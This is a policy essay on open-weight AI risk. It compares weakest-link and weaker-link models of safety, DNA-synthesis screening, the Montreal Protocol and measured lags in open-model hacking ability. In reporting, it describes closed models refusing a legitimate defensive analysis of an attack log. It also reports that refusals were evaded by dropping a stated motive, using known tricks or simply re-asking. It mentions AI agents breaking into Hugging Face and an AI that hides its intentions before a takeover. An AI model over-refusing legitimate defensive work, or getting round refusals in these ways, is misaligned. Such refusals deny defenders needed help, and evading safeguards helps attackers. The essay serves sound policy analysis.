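But ozone protection follows the sum rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the United States would gain benefits worth $1,373 billion if it made the protocol's cuts alone and $3,575 billion if the other members made them too. Acting alone would therefore have secured about 38 per cent of the benefit, whereas under a strict minimum rule it would have secured none. The treaty could also win countries over gradually, because a factory that stopped making the chemicals in 1995 did less damage than one that carried on. A threat against publishing weights, by contrast, has to work before the first release.

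Trade penalties also fail against countries that can do without the members' markets. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett contrasts the protocol with a treaty on Atlantic tuna, which had about 35 members. The members imposed trade restrictions, but a country with a large home market or buyers outside the treaty could ignore them. As members caught fewer fish and stocks recovered, outsiders also had more to gain by fishing. An open-weight developer with plenty of customers at home would be in a similar position, and could win more users as its rivals held back.

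#### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and investigate the customer. An attacker turned away by several companies needs only one that checks badly or not at all, and that company is the weakest link.

Many large suppliers screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of world capacity, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), which adds that nobody knows how much DNA goes unscreened. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members represent the majority of capacity. Even at 80 per cent, the gap matters. If each supplier had an independent one-in-five chance of not screening, an attacker who approached five would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't screen.

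Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders. He argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Screening costs money and delays orders, so suppliers that skip it may win business from those that don't. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for screening to be required by law.

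The US government took a partial step toward mandatory DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

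The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap, but neither had passed by mid-November. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 units from several companies and join them together (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover DNA-printing machines already in use.

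The policy may still influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such market-access rules could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's use of trade pressure, except that here the pressure comes from one large buyer.

Of the three cases, DNA screening is closest to the open-weight problem, because an attacker can look for the least careful source and a supplier may profit from being the only careless one. But a supplier that starts screening can refuse any order from then on, while a developer can't control copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. Purchasing rules also have less effect on a product that people can download free, although they could still affect a developer that sells other services.

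### Anthropic's call for global testing

Dario Amodei applied this reasoning to AI in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. He wrote that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree.

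Amodei thinks China might accept limited cooperation to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, because such attacks threaten China too. In game-theory terms, this suggests that China may prefer joint restraint on this danger and need only assurance that others will also hold back. He doesn't want to ban all open weights, and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a "public good". He also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

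His proposal would at least identify the weak links, but the statement sets no rule for what happens when a model fails, so a developer could take every test and publish anyway. Requiring developers to withhold or modify a model that fails would need the kind of penalties discussed above.

Amodei also wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He says this would mainly preserve an American lead, but would also hamper the training of models that US law can't reach. The restrictions could slow growth in the number of capable developers, but they also make agreement on testing harder, because China would be cooperating with people who openly want to keep it behind. The Montreal Protocol let countries that joined trade with other members, but Amodei's statement doesn't offer to ease the chip restrictions in return for accepting tests.

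### Whether universal participation is possible

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still think the conclusion is useless. If full participation is necessary, and some government or company will always refuse, developers may decide that any sacrifice is wasted. The growing number of capable developers makes this worse, since today's negotiators can't make commitments for developers that don't exist yet.

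Part of the answer is that the group that must take part is much smaller than "everyone". Three developers under two governments may be enough when a capability first appears, and every country that the Montreal Protocol needed eventually joined it. Governments can also choose rules that are easy to check. They spent decades trying to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little success. In the 1970s they agreed a convention requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which port inspectors could see. By 2003, its members accounted for almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, including tankers.

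Large training runs might allow similar checks, because they need many chips in one place. But if costs fall threefold a year, after two years an $11 million run will produce the same capability as a $100 million run does now, and inspectors looking for $100 million runs will miss it. These replies make a strong case for a temporary agreement on a new capability, but a much weaker one for a permanent agreement.

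### Who gets to enforce the rules

A body with the power to decide who may train or publish a capable model could protect established companies from competitors, or help one government control what others build. Barrett's Task Force chapter raises the same concern about world government, which he thinks would inevitably favour some groups over others. He therefore doesn't assume that countries would be better off giving up their sovereignty, even though sovereignty makes public goods harder to supply.

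Anthropic has already faced a version of this objection. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the company declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others signed. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Even a neutral test could favour companies like Anthropic, because a provider that hosts its model can keep safeguards in place that an open-weight developer can't. The difference in risk may be real, so this advantage doesn't show that the test is wrong, but it is a reason not to let closed developers write the test.

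Enforcement doesn't require a world authority. The members of the Montreal Protocol applied its trade restrictions themselves, and governments could do the same with AI while independent laboratories ran published tests. Amodei also supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so the rules wouldn't apply to most developers at first.

That exemption would shrink over time. If the rules apply above a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it falls to a third each year, a model that costs $100 million to train, which only a giant company could afford, would cost about $1.2 million four years later. Regulators would then have to supervise many of the start-ups and universities they had meant to exempt, or raise the threshold and let them publish a model they had considered too dangerous.

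## The view that the least cautious release does not set the level of safety

The case for making every capable developer take part depends on the minimum rule, which holds that the least cautious release sets the level of safety. If one careless release doesn't cancel out everyone else's caution, an agreement with gaps is still worth having, and so is a single developer's restraint. Some critics of the rule argue that many attackers never find or use the least protected model. Others point out that the people who repair software and screen DNA orders also protect the public, sometimes with the help of open models.

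### Attackers who don't look for the weakest model

The minimum rule describes an attacker who compares all the available models and takes the least protected one. A patient professional may do this. But a small-time fraudster may not want to pay for the hardware that a large open model needs, may not know how to install it, and may be used to a chatbot on his phone. If the chatbot refuses half his requests, he may put up with the refusals or give up on the fraud. In either case, the company that runs the chatbot has prevented some harm, even though a less careful rival has published the weights of its own model.

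In 1993 the economist Richard Cornes suggested what economists call a weaker-link rule, under which the smallest contribution matters most, the second smallest matters next, and even the largest still counts. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that few international problems depend only on the smallest contribution and that weaker-link rules often fit better. One of their examples is protection against computer viruses, where each user who takes precautions helps the network even if others take none.

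A power mean is a convenient way to write such a rule. If pᵢ is again the protection that developer i's decision leaves the public with, now on a scale from 0 to 1, then

S = [(p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + pₙʳ) / n]^(1/r).

When r is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of r give the least cautious developers more weight, and as r falls towards minus infinity, S approaches the minimum. Cornes and Hartley (2006) analyse games with a formula of this type in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, though they don't divide by n. At r = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/pᵢ.

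Suppose five developers are at 1 and one is at 0.2. The minimum is 0.2, the harmonic mean is 6/(5 + 5) = 0.6, and the average is 5.2/6, or about 0.87. The table shows what happens as more of the six drop to 0.2.

| Developers at 0.2 | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

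Under the harmonic mean, a developer can't excuse a release by pointing to a rival that has already published, because the second release still lowers the level of safety from 0.60 to 0.43. But the least cautious developer still matters most. When only one developer is at 0.2, a small improvement by that developer raises the harmonic mean 25 times as much as an equal improvement by one of the five careful developers.

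The figure of 0.6 also has a fairly natural interpretation as the average protection would-be attackers meet if 40 per cent of them seek out the least protected model and the rest use one of the six at random (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.87 ≈ 0.6).

The two calculations give different results when a release leaves no protection at all. A single zero makes the harmonic mean zero, as it does the minimum, and Cornes and Hartley treat zero contributions the same way for every negative r. The calculation with 40 per cent of attackers searching gives 0.5. Even a score of 0.02 lowers the harmonic mean to 0.11. Since users can strip most safeguards from published weights, a score close to zero is quite plausible for a dangerous model, so how reassuring the weaker-link rule is depends heavily on the choice of formula.

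#### Free-riding comes back

A weaker-link rule makes restraint more useful to the public, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave restraint to others. In the earlier game, b is the value of full protection to a developer and c is the cost of full restraint. Suppose five developers are at 1 and the sixth has to choose between 1 and 0.2. Under the minimum rule, the sixth loses 0.8b and saves 0.8c by dropping to 0.2, so it stays at 1 if b is greater than c. Under the harmonic mean, it loses only 0.4b for the same saving, so b has to be more than twice c. Under the average, b has to be more than six times c.

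Arce and Sandler give a small example in which players give in to this temptation. Each of two players can contribute zero, one or two units, and each unit contributed takes 2 off that player's payoff. If both contribute two units, each gets a payoff of 4, but either would then do better by cutting back. Leaving aside random choices, the only stable outcomes are those in which one player contributes one unit and gets 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. Trust wouldn't solve this game, although it was enough to solve the weakest-link game among developers that all preferred joint restraint.

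### What would show which rule fits

The minimum rule and a weaker-link rule predict different results when a company tightens the safeguards on a popular model while a less protected one of similar ability stays available. Under the minimum rule, the number of attacks shouldn't change, because attackers were already using the other model or will switch to it. Under a weaker-link rule, the number should fall. Investigators could also follow people whose accounts a provider has closed and find out how many carried on with open-weight models.

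Nobody seems to have studied systematically which models criminals use, but there is some evidence. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. In one case, a scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that attackers abuse the AI models that businesses run for their own staff and customers, and that one campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If every attacker chose the least protected model, cases like these should be rare.

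The count is badly skewed, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse of their own services and publish reports about it, whereas a criminal who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such record. Many attackers in the documented cases didn't switch to open weights, but no one can tell from those cases how many others did.

A study of open models themselves has a similar weakness. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining internet-accessible computers that run open models. Many ran versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, both widely used families, and in hundreds of cases somebody had deliberately removed the guardrails. The researchers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that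 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harm. Popularity clearly affects what people install, but most of these people probably weren't criminals, so their habits are a poor guide to what a criminal would choose. The researchers also warned that hackers could take over such machines and use the models on them, which would save the hackers from buying hardware.

More recent evidence suggests that hackers favour open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and that DeepSeek's models are particularly popular with hackers. This doesn't settle which rule fits, because hackers may choose these models for being capable and well known as well as easy to modify. Some Chinese developers, including Tencent with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, have recently reduced their models' offensive abilities,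 which may provide a better test. If hackers keep using older weights and the number of attacks doesn't fall, that would support the minimum rule.

Whether the least cautious release sets the level of safety may well depend on whether the attack is cyber or biological. Online crime involves many people, some with little skill, and the total harm is the sum of many incidents, so stopping those who won't look for another model removes their share of the harm. Computing costs also matter more when an attack takes hundreds of attempts, as solving some of the hacking puzzles in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests would have.

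Somebody trying to start an epidemic has to obtain materials and do a lot of laboratory work, so downloading a second model adds little effort. One success could also do more harm than many ordinary break-ins. For biology, it seems safer to assume that the least cautious release sets the level of safety. The main doubt is whether a lack of laboratory skill would stop most such people whatever model they had. If so, developers' decisions would matter less, however their releases combine to determine safety.

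### What defenders add

The minimum rule covers only what developers do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls risk management "a shared task" and lists others who share it, such as security firms that fix flaws, banks that block transactions and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. It also claims that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was written eleven months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and now looks wrong for cyberattacks, but the point about other defences still stands.

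Suppose developers' safeguards stop a share S of attempted attacks, and later defences stop a share d of those that remain. The share that succeeds is

(1 − S)(1 − d).

If S is 0.9 and d is 0.5, five in a hundred attempts succeed. If a careless release cuts S to 0.2, 40 in a hundred succeed. To get back to five, defenders would have to stop about 94 per cent of the attacks that reach them, up from 50 per cent. Someone can accept the minimum rule for S and still think this worth attempting, but the improvement has to be very large and come quickly.

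The calculation is more favorable for a developer whose model adds nothing for attackers because a rival has already cut S to 0.2. Any help the model gives defenders is then a gain. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, would cut successful attacks from 40 to 32.

#### The industry's letter

The technology industry made the defenders' case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep prices down through competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask the government to expand access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

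They also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses, rehearse attacks and respond to them. They add that closed models aren't automatically safe, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't see how they fail. If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure, whereas a wide community can examine open models and develop better safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute partly agrees. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that open weights allow widespread testing for flaws but also pose risks of their own.

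The letter started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. By 3 August it had more than 270, according to Microsoft. Many of them stand to gain from open weights. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers on which customers can run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish such models. Uber and DoorDash presumably want cheap AI.

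Commercial interest explains some signatures less clearly. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed at the launch that three leading closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI later signed. Both publish some open models, and they may also have wanted to avoid looking like the beneficiaries of a ban. Anthropic did not sign. It sells only closed models, so its objections deserve the same suspicion as Nvidia's enthusiasm.

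#### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders came from the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, describes an intruder made up of AI agents that stole credentials and moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Staff wanted AI models to read the more than 17,000 entries in the attackers' log and work out what the agents had done. The closed models they tried first, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands.

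Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems, which even a more helpful closed model couldn't have done.

People soon drew broader conclusions from the case. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Nvidia cited it when launching an Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face was more careful, although its business is built on sharing models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own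 machines and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The case shows that an open model was very useful to defenders after a break-in, but it does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Closed providers could also fix part of the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted service. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic already offers its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work.

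The attack does count against a strict weakest-link view in another way, because it did not involve the least cautious release. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, running in a test with their safeguards switched off, and nobody had published their weights.

Open-weight developers can also help defenders before a release. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Even a few weeks' warning may help, because a software company can use that time to fix a flaw and send the update to its customers.

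#### Biology

In a statement published through Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access and competition, but objected to the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He said the opposite seemed "at least as likely". His main example was biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

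In the formula, a release would cut S at once, while d would stay the same for years. The same model might help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Hugging Face's success is therefore very weak evidence about biology, where defenders can't install a patch overnight. This argument doesn't establish that present models can do what Amodei fears.

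The letter doesn't mention biology. Its best answer is that open models allow "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" by many outsiders, and that protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Its signatories could say that Amodei is guessing about a danger that tests should establish first. Amodei, who proposes global safety tests, also wants testing to settle the question, so the two sides are closer than the public argument suggested.

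The letter's signatories and Amodei differ over what counts as a demonstrated harm. If a laboratory test before release counts, they could support much the same rule. If the harm has to happen in the world first, the rule is useless against an engineered epidemic, because nobody can recall the weights that made it possible. The letter's wording allows either reading. The American government may not have been doing the tests that would help. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models.

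### Waiting for a first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason not to restrict open weights now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run and says he would be shocked if defenders prevented every serious incident. But he expects governments to act after the first limited disaster, so he thinks trying to restrict open weights before then would waste effort that people worried about AI need for other things.

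Alexander thinks voters and politicians resent paying to prepare for a threat, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has hurt someone. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid as examples. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by a superintelligent AI in that group, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He leaves out hacking because, although criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet stopped working.

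Alexander makes the same case for biology, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread between people readily enough for a small attack to grow. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a poisoning campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. Alexander expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything. Since the coalition behind open weights is strong and sincere, fighting it before then would use up all the campaigners' political capital and still fail.

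He concedes that the first disaster may not be a small one. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempts one. If λ is the yearly rate of attacks that people would recognise as AI-assisted, and T is the number of years this improvement takes, the chance of getting no warning is e^(−λT).

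Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. T is three years if each doubling takes four months, and 18 months if each takes two.

| Recognised attacks per year | No warning, T = 3 years | No warning, T = 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 every two years | 22% | 47% |

These rates are invented, but the lower rows are hard to dismiss, because an attack has to be recognised as AI-assisted before it can serve as a warning about AI. Investigators may never learn that a dead or silent culprit had a model on his laptop. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would raise λ, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. The second reply is weaker, because a government frightened by hacking might require developers to remove hacking skills from their models but leave biological ones.

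Waiting is also riskier with open weights because a ban after the first attack would stop later releases but leave every earlier model in circulation, including any that are much more dangerous than the one the attacker used. A ban in one country also wouldn't bind developers in another. If the last models published before the ban could already help with a far worse attack, the first attack would have come too late to serve as a warning by Alexander's own test.

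Events since he wrote give his political prediction some support. In October 2026, after a year of serious incidents but no catastrophe, China's commerce ministry proposed its export ban on AI tools for attacking infrastructure. CrowdStrike reported the attacks in 14 countries the same month. Ding and Anderson write that the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models. But they quote an analyst who thinks Beijing wants control of a strategic asset, so fear of misuse may only partly explain the proposal.

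American policy fits Alexander's account less well. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get past Fable's safeguards on hacking (Fortune, 2026). It did so without waiting for a disaster, which suggests that early restriction is less hopeless than Alexander supposes. However, it is easier to stop one company from distributing a hosted model than to overcome opposition from more than 270 organisations that want open weights left alone.

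## How closely rival weights replace the ones withheld

A developer that withholds its model's weights may gain useful time or achieve nothing, depending on how closely rival models can replace its own. Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, especially at hacking. There is much less evidence on how far a developer's open-weight rivals trail its own model, which is what it needs to know when deciding whether to publish the weights.

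### Three gaps

Suppose a closed model in January is the first that can break into a certain kind of network. Developer A publishes weights with the same ability in June, and developer B does so in July. The first open model trails the closed one by five months, but if A had withheld its weights, attackers would have had to wait only one more month.

The five months are what the closed developer's restraint was worth, because attackers would have had the ability in January if it had published. A's restraint is worth only

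(date of the next open model with the same ability) − (date of A's release).

B's restraint is worth nothing here, since A's weights are already out.

These two gaps can change independently. If open-weight developers were all a year behind OpenAI but within a week of each other, none of them could achieve much by holding back alone, even though the long lag would make restraint look valuable.

Models with similar general ability can also differ at dangerous tasks. Two models may do equally well at school mathematics, yet one may be much better at writing working attacks, which is the ability an attacker cares about.

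### Open models against closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by about four months on average since January. It measured ability with a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

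A lag in months doesn't show how much better the closed models are. The average gap in May was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's analysis, makes the same distinction using another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

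Two government bodies measured hacking ability in July 2026. One was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

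AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated network also had no staff trying to remove the intruder.

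The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, in hacking ability, and to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months on its index of cyber ability, on which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model.

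| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
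| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

This table shows no clear trend. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its own figures the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure is higher than most of the July ones, and press reports in late November put the gap at up to nine months. The nine-month figure would show that the gap had really widened only if it came from similar tasks and a similar choice of models.

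CAISI found that open models lag less at hacking than in general, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that they lag more. A developer therefore can't use a general score to show that its model adds nothing for hackers.

How closely GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models depends on the test. It scored 84.5 per cent on a benchmark of finding known software flaws, above Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) instead compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier, because both can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found the model very capable in its own tests. Even though it was half a year behind the best closed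 model, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Measurement errors push the estimates in both directions. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly and make the gap look too wide. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a patient attacker would.

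### One open developer against the next

Hardly any studies were designed to measure how quickly one open-weight developer's model replaces another's. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models in 2025, but the more recent evidence comes only from studies designed for other purposes.

On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from November 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched one from February 2026, so DeepSeek was a little over two months of closed-model progress behind Z.ai. In the simulated network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model that wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it came out.

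The table compares models by their CAISI scores on several kinds of task. The last column gives the best score among Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 |
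| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | about 32 | 70.5 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | – | 57.2 |

On these tests, the two open models are much closer to each other than to the best closed models. They are almost level in science and about 7 points apart on the hacking puzzles, where the best closed model is 31 points ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's puzzle score from part of the set.

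DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which came out within about ten weeks of one another last winter, also scored close together on Epoch AI's general index, from 144.6 to 148.2. That 3.6-point spread is less than half the average gap between open and closed models. The margin of error on each score spans about 9 points, so the index can't reliably rank the four.

Release dates are the most direct evidence because they show how long each leading open model stayed ahead at hacking. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and was probably the open-weight model most capable of hacking at the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test then found Kimi K3 better. Moonshot published K3's weights in late July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

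| Leading open-weight model at hacking | Weights published | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | About six weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Late July | About a month |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | At least seven weeks |

If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited about six weeks for an open model at least as good, and they would have had V4-Pro in the meantime. This rough estimate is based on three releases by two companies and assumes that Moonshot would have kept to its schedule. It also compares the models on only a few tests, which may not cover the skill an attacker needs.

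GLM-5.3 may be harder to replace, because Moonshot and Tencent have since reduced their newest models' offensive abilities. If other developers do the same, a model that merely keeps its hacking skills could stay in the lead for a long time, and Z.ai's decisions would matter much more than they did in June.

Kimi K3 also isn't a substitute for everyone. It has nearly four times as many weights as GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A criminal who can barely afford to run GLM-5.2 might have to wait for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance within a year, so someone working at home could wait much longer than six weeks.

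How well one model replaces another also depends on what it costs to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may therefore prefer DeepSeek's V4-Pro to Z.ai's more capable GLM-5.2. If DeepSeek withheld V4-Pro, he would lose its low price, which capability scores don't measure.

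### Safeguards at similar capability

An attacker can use a closed model's extra ability only if the provider allows it. When the non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service, where the company could have added filters or blocked the account. The downloaded weights come without such filters, so they are likely to be at least as permissive as the model SaferAI tested. If the hosted model had refused every request, that would have been very weak evidence of how the weights behave.

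CAISI did test the downloaded weights, and its results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack on a browser component and gave no purpose. It complied with sensitive biology questions more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. So GLM-5.2 has some refusal training, but an attacker can avoid much of it by not stating a motive.

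Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. AISI had even less trouble with V4-Pro. When the model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

These differences in refusals hardly matter to a determined attacker choosing between two open models, because he can remove the refusals from either, but they matter a great deal when one of the models is closed. Opus 4.7 may be better at hacking, but an attacker whose requests it refuses will get more from GLM-5.2. If an open model is withheld, his realistic alternatives are mostly other open models, so the short gaps between open-weight developers matter more than the longer gap between open and closed models.

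### What attackers have used

CrowdStrike reported the largest documented case on 29 October 2026. A hacking group linked to China, which the company calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the group used ARTEX, a program that lets AI agents carry out break-ins, running mainly on a DeepSeek model. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.

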